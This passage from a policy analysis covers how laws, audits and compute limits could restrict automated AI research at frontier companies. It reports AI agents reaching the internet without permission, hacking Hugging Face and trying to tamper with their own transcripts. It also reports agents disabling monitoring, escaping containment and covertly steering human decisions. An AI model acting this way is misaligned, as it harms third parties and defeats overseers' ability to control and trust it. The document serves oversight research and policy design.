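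Maintainers also have an easier job than a regulator would. They can reject a contribution because it looks careless, without proving how the contributor made it. Deno, for example, rejects contributions on suspicion of undisclosed AI use. If the maintainers are wrong, a contributor loses some work, and the project loses a bug fix that someone else can write. A regulator trying to stop a research project or fine a company would need evidence that could survive an appeal. Companies also do most AI research privately, so outsiders receive no contributions to question.

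Open-source commit histories would not supply that evidence either. Some projects require contributors to note in the history that AI helped, but Requests, a widely used Python library, requires them to remove tags that name an AI as co-author and to take full ownership of every line. An inspector could not tell whether a missing tag meant that a person had written the code.

### How supervision weakens

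Autonomy depends partly on settings that the user controls. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer modes in which an automated reviewer, instead of the user, checks a coding agent's risky actions. In Claude Code, users can choose which categories of action the reviewer blocks and which exceptions it allows. A customer can therefore give an agent much more freedom without buying a different model. To prevent this, a seller would have to lock the settings for everyone, or detect AI research and lock them only in those cases.

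Companies have a strong reason to reduce supervision, because waiting for people slows agents down. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the agent could do the same work without waiting, a ten-hour session would take two hours. The gain would be smaller if people's answers prevented mistakes that the agent would otherwise have to correct. Still, a business whose agents wait this long would pay for fewer interruptions, and an AI company racing others would feel even more pressure to reduce them.

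A person who formally remains in charge may also stop making real decisions. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favor in 86% of cases. The agent didn't necessarily persuade all of them, since half would have chosen that option by chance if there were two equally attractive ones. But the result does suggest that an agent can strongly influence a choice by preparing the options. Anthropic itself has reported that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

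The problem grows when one person directs many agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If each needed one human decision an hour, and each decision took a person five minutes, the company would need 2,500 people on duty around the clock. If each decision took ten seconds, it would need about 83. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that required hourly human approval, but in the second, nobody would have time to read much of what they approved.

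In some projects, agents write more than people could read. OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. In mathematics, a computer can check the finished proof, so nobody has to read the rest. Most AI research has no equivalent check, so a person who approves its results has to trust a summary that agents probably wrote.

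Anthropic's safety monitoring has the same shortage of human attention. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them. At that rate, reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident would take almost two years, though a company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

Starting a review quickly may not be enough either. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but no one stopped the run for another two and a half hours.

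### Logging permissions and approvals

The best reply to these objections is that a regulator can inspect an agent's permissions and approvals, even though nobody can remove its underlying skill. An agent cannot use a large cluster unless some system gives it access. That system can record which agent requested access, what it requested, who approved the request and when.

Suppose a law required a named person to approve every experiment above a certain size. An inspector would compare the cluster's record of the jobs it ran with the list of approvals. If 200 jobs exceeded the limit and only 190 had an approval, the company would have to explain the other ten. The inspector would not have to read any code or decide whether a bug fix counted as AI research. The inspector could also check the approval times, since someone who approved a forty-page plan after eight seconds could not have read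 it.

Regulators can also test the quality of approval. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberately flawed proposals among the real ones and measuring how many the staff reject. The US Transportation Security Administration already tests airport screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays and recording how often they notice. No AI company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

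Such tests would give only a rough measure, because the decisions that matter most are rare. If staff rejected 16 of 20 flawed proposals, the measured rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. Staff who suspected a test would also be more careful than usual. A regulator could still distinguish staff who catch most flaws from staff who approve almost everything.

Records are useful only if agents cannot avoid them. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and agents with strong hacking skills have escaped restrictions meant to contain them. The most reliable records would therefore come from systems the agents cannot alter, such as the software that assigns chips to jobs. The company would have to protect those systems from its agents as carefully as from outside hackers.

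This kind of audit suits a few large companies with shared clusters, security teams and separate people to request and approve work, but it is much less suited to commercial customers. A programmer who runs a coding agent at home on rented chips chooses the settings, gives the instructions and approves the results, so the approval log would list only that programmer.

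## Drawing the line by user: rules for AI companies

A law could apply only to the few companies that build frontier models. Everyone else, such as a programmer working at home, could buy a coding agent and use it for anything, including AI research. The frontier companies could still sell coding agents, but the law would limit how their own staff used them.

In principle, a rule that applies only to AI companies answers the objection better than a line based on task or autonomy, because other customers keep the product even if their work looks the same as AI research. Suppose a bank and a frontier AI company both use Claude Code to find out why a large overnight job keeps crashing. The model, the skill and most of the commands may be identical. At the bank, the job calculates interest and the rule doesn't apply. At the AI company, the job trains a model, and the rule could require a person's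 approval or forbid the agent from working on it. The rule also avoids the need to screen millions of customers' sessions for AI research.

Such a rule would also do the opposite of Claude Fable 5's filter, which restricted customers but not Anthropic's own researchers.

IFP proposes something close to this. Government and industry would agree in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, or into serving customers and building applications. IFP does not think automation justifies such a step yet. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, to work out the thresholds, so the proposal does not yet define what the companies it covers would be forbidden to do.

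### What the laws and bills require inside a company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of their models. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires a similar framework. IFP points out that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. A company can therefore comply with both without revealing how much of its AI research is automated.

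According to IFP, neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident that happened there in July. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe how about 1,200 internal agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

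The *FRONTIER Act*, a US House bill, has stronger provisions on internal use. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and others. The bill sets three tiers of duties.

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and note whether they involved internal use.
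- A large developer must also publish a framework covering its decisions to use models internally, hire an outside auditor every year, and send the Commerce Department a summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months.
- A very large developer must also hire a licensed verification organization, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems, to assess whether its safeguards are adequate. These assessments have to cover internal use.

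*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no actual harm. One of those three is loss of control of a model, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July incident.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's internal use of a frontier model, as well as its development or release, if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Fines could reach $10 million a day.

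However, the bill does not define automated AI research or treat it as a risk in itself. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evades control. A company whose agents doubled the speed of its research could leave the speedup out of its quarterly summary if it saw no such risk. The Secretary also could not suspend the research just because it was fast.

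### A definition of automated research in two words

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, comes closest to defining automated AI research. His office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, lists AI systems "accelerating their own development" among the reasons for the bill. A developer would have seven days to report evidence that a model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can "materially accelerate or automate" work on advanced AI, including research, engineering and evaluation. The duty would apply only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

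The words "when unprompted" exclude most of what companies do now. The Anthropic engineer who had Claude diagnose the crashing training jobs had prompted it, so on a literal reading the company would not have to report it. The clause would cover an agent that was sent to fix a data pipeline and began improving the training recipe on its own initiative. It might also cover an agent that received only a broad goal and chose the research itself, but the bill doesn't define how much instruction counts as a prompt.

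With the two words, this clause misses most automated research. If a legislator deleted them to turn the clause into a restriction, it would cover the commercial tools that banks and shops buy, because any good coding agent can materially accelerate AI engineering when someone asks it to. The clause could work without the words if it applied to use inside a frontier AI company instead of a model's demonstrated ability.

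The bill would also bar governments from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety.

### Europe and the current status of the texts

The EU's AI Act regulates models mainly when companies put them on the market. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before its release. Its preamble also suggests that a company's purely internal use of its own model does not put the model on the market, unless that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights.

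Companies can choose to follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider when assessing risks, but it doesn't limit the use of that ability. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite the code and both state laws in concluding that mandatory reporting either covers internal AI research poorly or does not specify what to measure. The Commission's most drastic remedy, taking a model off the market, would deprive customers of it while the company's researchers could go on using it. A line based on the user is meant to do the opposite.

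| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Duties for internal use | Power to stop internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Published framework and regular risk summaries | None |
| RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Published framework | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Before the House; sponsors have since revised it | Framework, audits, risk summaries, incident reports and outside verification | Emergency orders |
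| AI Incident Reporting Act | Before a House committee | Reports of incidents and capabilities | None |
| EU AI Act and code | In force; the code is voluntary | Risk assessment, mainly for models on the market | Mainly limited to models on the market |

The two state laws and Moran's bill are therefore essentially disclosure rules. The FRONTIER Act adds outside verification and emergency orders, and the EU's Act requires companies to reduce risks as well as describe them. None of these measures prohibits a frontier AI company from automating its research.

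The American bills may change considerably. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that Moran's bill went to the same committee on June 25. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. Democrats take the majority in January, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). Sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill the present Congress has not passed.

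The July text would also have overridden closely related state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Two newer proposals would do the same: the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, and the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

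Requiring approval before release would not by itself restrict automated research. A company that had to wait six months for a license could spend those months using the model to develop its successor, so a licensing law would need a separate rule for internal use.

### Who counts as a frontier AI company

Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that it focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). To count as a large developer under the bill, a company must have trained a model above the 10^26 computing threshold and, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. To count as very large, it must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least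 $10 billion.

An earlier draft relied on revenue above $500 million, according to *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Rep. Trahan's office. The July text adds a spending test, which makes sense for a rule about research, but companies must also meet the revenue test. A company that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on automated research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report serious incidents, but not publish a framework or summarize its internal-use risks. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a research company worth $32 billion whose website has about 320 words. A company that keeps its best model for its own research may have very little revenue, so a restriction on automated research should drop the revenue test.

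Another weakness of the computing threshold is that the regulator could raise it but not lower it. If the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, as the MIRI researchers estimate, then in two years a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with a ninth of the operations and fall outside the bill. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest basing the strictest duties on how good a company's AI systems are at AI research. This standard would keep up with progress, but someone would have to test the systems, including unreleased ones.

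Universities and ordinary cloud customers are easier to classify. The bill does not exempt universities, but a university would count as a frontier developer only if it trained a model above the threshold. If a company trains such a model on rented computers, the developer is that company, not the cloud provider. The bill does not cover the millions of people who run coding agents in the cloud, because they have never trained a frontier model.

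Contractors are harder to classify. If a contractor works on a frontier company's systems, the company can reasonably treat this as internal use. But the company could also give an unreleased model to an outside firm and pay the firm to run experiments. The bill's definition of deployment excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and the bill does not define internal use. The outside firm's work might therefore count as neither deployment nor internal use. A restriction should treat contract research for a frontier company as the company's own research.

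The most difficult choice is whether to let staff who maintain the commercial product use coding agents. A company-wide ban would be easy to check, but it would stop Anthropic's engineers from using Claude Code to repair Claude Code, while engineers at every other software company could still use it. A ban limited to researchers would depend on job titles. OpenAI already uses "researcher" for people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and a company could just as easily call its researchers product engineers.

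A better rule would depend on the systems an agent can reach. Agents with access only to the billing system, the apps and the customer service tools could work as freely as agents at a bank. Agents that could change training code, start experiments or read unreleased research results would have to follow the restriction. The company already controls access with passwords and permissions, so an inspector could check which systems each agent can open. Someone would still have to decide which systems belong to research, but only once for each system instead of once for each request.

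### A product engineer, a start-up and an affiliate

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company maintains the customer app for its coding agent. The engineer first asks the agent to fix an export button. The rule based on systems allows this, just as it would at a shop. The agent then speeds up the routine that produces answers for customers. The training team uses the same routine in reinforcement learning, so the change would also make training cheaper.

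The rule could let the engineer put the faster routine into the product but require a person to approve it before the training team copies it. If the product staff made 1,000 changes a week and 30 affected code that the training team also used, people would have to review only those 30. But if the engineer improved the coding agent itself, the company's researchers would get a better tool along with everyone else, without this review, much as Intology made Claude a better researcher by running it inside Locus. A regulator could prevent this only by delaying improvements to the commercial product or keeping them from the company's researchers.

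Suppose a start-up buys the same agent and uses it to find better ways of training small models. The start-up has never trained a frontier model, so the FRONTIER Act, which draws the line by user, doesn't apply and the work is legal. The proposal deliberately exempts small developers, on the assumption that the danger comes from combining capable agents with a frontier company's resources. Someone who thinks automated research is dangerous wherever it happens will see this exemption as a loophole.

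The answer is less clear if the start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model that someone else trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill counts the computing for "the original training run" as well as later modifications. The start-up could therefore inherit the original developer's total and become a frontier developer after a day of fine-tuning on a few chips, or the term might cover only companies that did the original training. Even on the broader reading, the start-up would not have to report on internal-use risk until it met the revenue and spending tests. Under Moran's bill, it could be covered if its changes brought the model up to a threshold set by the Commerce Department.

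Suppose the start-up grows and trains its own frontier model. Over three years, it earns $60 million and spends $100 million, then $300 million, then $700 million on AI development. Its total spending of $1.1 billion would make it a large developer, and it would have at least 90 days to publish a framework. A company that had built its whole research process around agents would need a longer transition before a restriction took effect.

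Finally, suppose a frontier company moves 200 researchers to a sister company. The sister company runs small experiments with the frontier company's agents, never trains a large model, and sends the best recipes back. The FRONTIER Act adds the revenue and spending of affiliates together, so the move would not lower the frontier company's totals. But the bill's duties fall on the developer that trained the frontier model, and the sister company has not trained one. The bill also leaves open whether the sister company's use of the model counts as the frontier company's internal use.

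The definition of an affiliate makes this worse. It covers companies that control one another, or share an owner, "through an intermediary". Read literally, it omits subsidiaries that the frontier company owns directly, though a court might not read it that way. American company law usually covers both direct and indirect control, and a restriction should do the same. The restriction should also apply to the affiliates themselves, not just count their money.

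Even then, the 200 researchers could resign, start an independent company and sell their recipes to their former employer. To cover this, the law could require the frontier company to certify that any recipe it buys came from research it could legally have done itself. The seller would then have to keep records of how it developed the recipe, which would extend part of the restriction to a company outside the law's definition.

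### Uncovered rivals and evidence inside companies

Research could move to small companies without any such arrangement, because their staff are free to use agents. These companies would find it hard to test ideas at the scale of a frontier model, and buying enough computing power to do so would bring them closer to the spending threshold of $1 billion over three years. But they could still do a great deal of research while spending less than that. Lowering the threshold would bring more of this research under the rules but create more paperwork for start-ups.

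Foreign competitors are a bigger problem. The FRONTIER Act covers companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese developer with American customers, but US inspectors would have no practical way to examine the developer's research in China. IFP thinks the threat of legal action could be enough to enforce rules within the United States, but warns that enforcing them only there could put American companies at a disadvantage.

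Requiring a summary every three months would hardly slow a company down, while banning automated research could eliminate much of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. A legislator could therefore require reporting now and make the restriction conditional on similar limits abroad. That condition would work only if countries could check one another's compliance.

Much of the evidence a regulator would need exists only inside the companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, so research could become heavily automated before outsiders noticed. Moran's bill could make this worse, because developers would have to report an event only once they know or reasonably believe it has happened. A company that chose not to measure how much its agents speed up research would have less to report.

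Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard measurements, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces, improvements in the efficiency of algorithms, and how a company divides its spending between people, experiments and agents. IFP wants companies to publish similar information but opposes requiring it by law, and would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management. Voluntary publication may be enough to inform policy, but it would not be enough to enforce a restriction, since a company near the limit would have the strongest reason to withhold its figures, and Anthropic has already redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

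The FRONTIER Act partly solves this by giving verification organizations access to unredacted material. But it would require them to report only once every six months. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would more than triple between two reports. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider placing auditors permanently inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with inspectors at power plants.

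Employees are another source of evidence. SB 53 protects those who report activities that they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or break the law. An employee who knew only that agents had taken over most of the research might meet neither condition today. If a law restricted that use, that employee could report a violation without having to show that it was likely to cause a catastrophe.

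A rule for so few companies would also be easy to abuse. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favored. The FRONTIER Act provides some protection against this by requiring the Secretary to give reasons for an emergency order, justify it at a hearing if the company requests one, and defend it in court. A permanent restriction would need similar protection, especially if officials could change the thresholds or grant exemptions.

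## Limiting computing power for experiments instead of the agent

A rule that covers only frontier AI companies could limit the computing power they use for experiments and leave their coding agents unrestricted. Selling a coding agent takes computing power for inference, but advancing the frontier also takes computing power for experiments. Suppose a bank's agent and an AI company's agent each finish a program overnight. The bank's agent tests its program in seconds on an ordinary server. The AI company's program trains a trial model, which has to run on hundreds of chips for days before anyone knows whether the idea works. If a law limited the chip time available for such experiments, the company could use the same agent as the bank, but many of the agent's ideas would have to wait for chips.

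An inspector enforcing this limit would only have to count chips and hours. Most businesses would not notice it because they never train a large model. But it would also apply to experiments that people design, so it would restrict AI research as a whole.

A fixed limit on experiment compute would slow research, but progress could still speed up as agents improved. By the formula Tadepalli used to analyze Anthropic's acceleration, if agents doubled research labor, a regulator would have to cut experiment compute to about 43% of its earlier level to hold progress at its original pace, and to about 6% if agents multiplied research labor by ten.

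The formula assumes that extra labor can always partly make up for missing compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. If so, a limit would slow research more than the formula suggests. But researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and further research might make this more accurate.

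### The draft treaty's limits in chips and days

MIRI's draft treaty limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Both versions set the same limits in Article IV.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval and possible monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

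For training runs in the middle band, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires developers to provide their training code, their data and an estimate of the operations. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing at the site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe, even above 10^24 operations.

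The treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format and about twice as many in an 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues assume that developers use the faster format and get half of the chip's top speed, which comes to about 989 trillion useful operations a second. In one day, 16 chips therefore perform

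16 × 989 × 10^12 × 86,400 ≈ 1.37 × 10^21 operations.

At that rate they reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters, assuming they run just as efficiently.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
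| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Many existing models were trained with more computing than the ban would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26. Article IV would therefore stop companies from training new frontier models by current methods, whether or not agents did the research. Some other proposals would allow much more. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four that ban training runs above a set size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

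Article IV has a more basic problem for a legislator who wants to limit experiments, because it limits the computing power used in each run and not the total. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete about 850 runs of just under 10^22 operations every day without asking permission. The treaty would catch some of these runs because it counts a large search over training settings as a single run, and it relies on its separate research ban to stop the rest.

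A rule based on computing power alone would have to cap the total used by all of a company's experiments. For example, a regulator could allow the equivalent of 1,000 H100s running for a month, or about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The company could use this for two runs of 10^24 operations or about 250 runs of 10^22. Research judgement would become more valuable, because the company could no longer test everything its agents proposed.

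A limit on a cluster's speed would be simpler to check than a budget. Anthony Aguirre's proposal, one of those Koopmanschap and Barten compared, sets a ceiling of 10^20 operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. But a limit on speed alone doesn't distinguish experiments from inference for customers, so it would restrict the commercial service too.

### A budget for agents

A narrower rule would cap only the computing power that agents may use without a person's approval. Pistillo and colleagues already want companies to track how much they allow. The cap would limit how far agents could get by proposing an experiment, running it and acting on the result without human involvement, but it would not limit the total amount of research.

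Like other limits on agents' permissions, the allowance has to cover all of a company's agents together. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents could use one H100 for an hour a day without approval, together they could perform about 10^23 operations a day, enough for ten training runs at the size where the treaty's oversight begins.

A low allowance would bring back hurried approvals, while a high one would let agents run most small experiments by themselves. A regulator could set a low limit for the agents' total and a much lower one for any single run, so that people would see the large experiments first.

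### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

OpenAI restricted some of its own training in the summer of 2026, a rare test of a partial limit. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

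Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued during the pause. This supports the main idea behind a compute limit, since OpenAI held back its largest experiments without withdrawing its coding agent. The company also paused some inference in its research clusters, so it could evidently distinguish those clusters from the computers serving customers.

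A second restriction followed on August 7, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The company required staff to run Astra in more secure research environments, which reduced the computing power available to it. OpenAI reports that over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

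These percentages imply that for every 100 chips working on Astra-class models before August 7, about 293 were working on other models. A week later, the numbers were about 41 and 343. The total fell by about 2%, from 393 to 384.

OpenAI interprets this as substitution, and researchers told the company they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. A regulator who looked only at Astra would have seen the work fall by more than half, even though the company was running almost as much reinforcement learning as before.

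Whether a limit on one class of model has failed depends on its purpose. If the danger comes from the most capable model, moving chips to weaker models reduces it. But the limit does little to slow AI research, because the company can use the chips for other experiments. At OpenAI, most of the freed computing power went to training other models, not to safety research or serving customers, which IFP wants to encourage. A law with IFP's aim would have to limit the total computing power for experiments, so that the company could use the spare chips only for permitted purposes.

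This example covers only one week at one company, and OpenAI wanted to improve security, not to reduce research. The starting point was also unusual, because most of the Astra experiments between July 20 and August 6 were tests of new safety and security measures. The number of chips does not show whether the work on other models was as useful as the work it replaced.

### Where experiments and serving overlap

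A limit on total experiments still has to distinguish experiments from serving customers, and reinforcement learning blurs that distinction. When a coding model practices on programming tasks, it generates its attempts by inference, the same operation the company runs when a customer asks for code. Training differs only in the later updates to the model's parameters.

The treaty counts reinforcement learning as training. But a company could generate the model's attempts at tasks on the chips that serve its customers and send only the results to its training cluster. If attempts took up 80% of the chip time, for example, and only the parameter updates counted, a budget of 1,000 chip-days would allow 5,000 chip-days of reinforcement learning. A regulator could count the attempts as well, but would then have to find out which of the model's outputs the company later used for training. *International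 Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that people already disagree about whether compute thresholds should cover only a model's initial training or also later training and inference.

A limit on experiments deliberately does not restrict the inference that agents use to read papers, plan experiments and write code. *The Closing Window* warns that models able to automate AI research could make rapid progress on algorithms through inference alone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it afterwards.

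Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, says that banning large training runs while allowing inference and small experiments works only until someone trains a dangerous model. After that, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was using inference for AI development, which Scher considers a much harder problem. They would again have to recognize AI research from what an agent was doing, which a compute limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

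Companies that sell coding agents may also have to train their models further, for example to handle a new programming language or to stop making a dangerous mistake. The treaty's limit of 10^23 operations for existing models allows about 28 hours on 1,000 H100s, which is enough for many small updates but not for the largest reinforcement learning runs. A regulator could give product updates a separate computing budget, but a better coding agent would also help the company's own researchers.

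A budget could also discourage safety work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers. If this extra inference counted against the budget, a company could run more experiments by monitoring them less, so the rule should exempt monitoring.

### Small experiments and better algorithms

Agents could still discover a great deal within a tight budget if useful experiments are small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing each took to develop. Developers limited to eight H100s could still have made half of these improvements. They could also have made half under a limit equal to the total computing used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely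 to slow progress in algorithms dramatically.

Counting algorithmic improvements does not show how much each one helped. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both helped more as training runs grew, and the computing power used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. If this is right, limiting large runs would also hold back much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress, because many of the gains appear only in large runs.

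The two findings are compatible because researchers may discover a better method on a few chips, but the method may save little until someone uses it in a very large run. Barnett also found that among the improvements that took significant computing, the amount needed doubled every year, so a fixed limit should exclude more of them over time. A regulator who wanted to slow both the discovery and the use of new methods would need to limit both experiments and large runs. If only experiments were limited, a company could keep discovering methods and apply them in its next large run, and if only large runs were limited, it could accumulate methods and use them all once the limit ended.

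Better algorithms also weaken any fixed threshold. The MIRI researchers assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which is at the low end of the estimates in *The Closing Window*. The highest estimate is 60-fold a year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, the requirement would fall to the treaty's limit of 10^24 in about four years and two months at the slow rate, and in less than 14 months at the fast rate.

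Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the slow rate. They would therefore let the head of the treaty's technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, and the change could last up to 30 days without the executive council's approval. A national law could give its regulator a similar power, but companies would then have to plan expensive training runs without knowing whether those runs would still be legal.

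### Finding and counting the chips

A government could check most of its own companies' experiments using records the companies already keep. Rival governments would first have to establish that neither was hiding chips from the other.

New chips are the easiest to track. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the specialized memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and track it to a declared data center. Under the treaty, governments would list their large clusters within 120 days, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

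Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which it has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large data centers.

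Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of detection with the time each site would need for a run of 10^24 operations.

| Size of undeclared site | Detection if nobody disguises it | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Mostly possible, because large cooling towers stand out | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | Difficult, because the cooling resembles a hospital's or hotel's | 12 days |
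| 100 H100s | Very difficult, because the site fits in a 12-meter container | 117 days |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could therefore break the treaty's limit in less than two weeks. A run of 10^26 operations would take those chips more than three years, or 10,000 chips about four months, so governments could verify a limit near the present frontier much more easily than the treaty's lower one. They would have little hope of finding every small experiment, since a hidden site with 100 chips could run a dozen eight-chip experiments at once.

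The figure of 10,000 H100s comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a government that disguised a site might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s there. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest rewarding whistleblowers, who could reveal a site that satellites had missed. The treaty adds challenge inspections, in which one country asks for access to a suspicious site in another.

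### Telling training from serving

Inspectors at a declared data center would still have to find out what the chips were doing. Scher describes a method that limits communication between groups of chips. In a large training run, each group works on different data, and the groups repeatedly exchange updates to the model's parameters. Groups that serve customers hardly need to communicate with one another. If a regulator slowed the connections between groups of 64 chips, for example, customers would notice little, but large training runs would become very inefficient.

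This limit would not prevent experiments small enough to run on one group of machines. It also would not stop a company from producing attempts for reinforcement learning, because that requires no more communication between groups than serving a model does. Better methods of training across scattered machines would weaken the limit further.

IFP describes four other technologies:

- Meters would record a data center's power use and other signals, from which inspectors could infer the type of work.
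- Secure features inside the chips would confirm facts about their use without revealing the company's data.
- Spot checks would rerun a small sample of the declared work and compare the results.
- A trusted AI inspector, much like the AI reviewers that Scher suggests, would check confidential records and then erase its memory.

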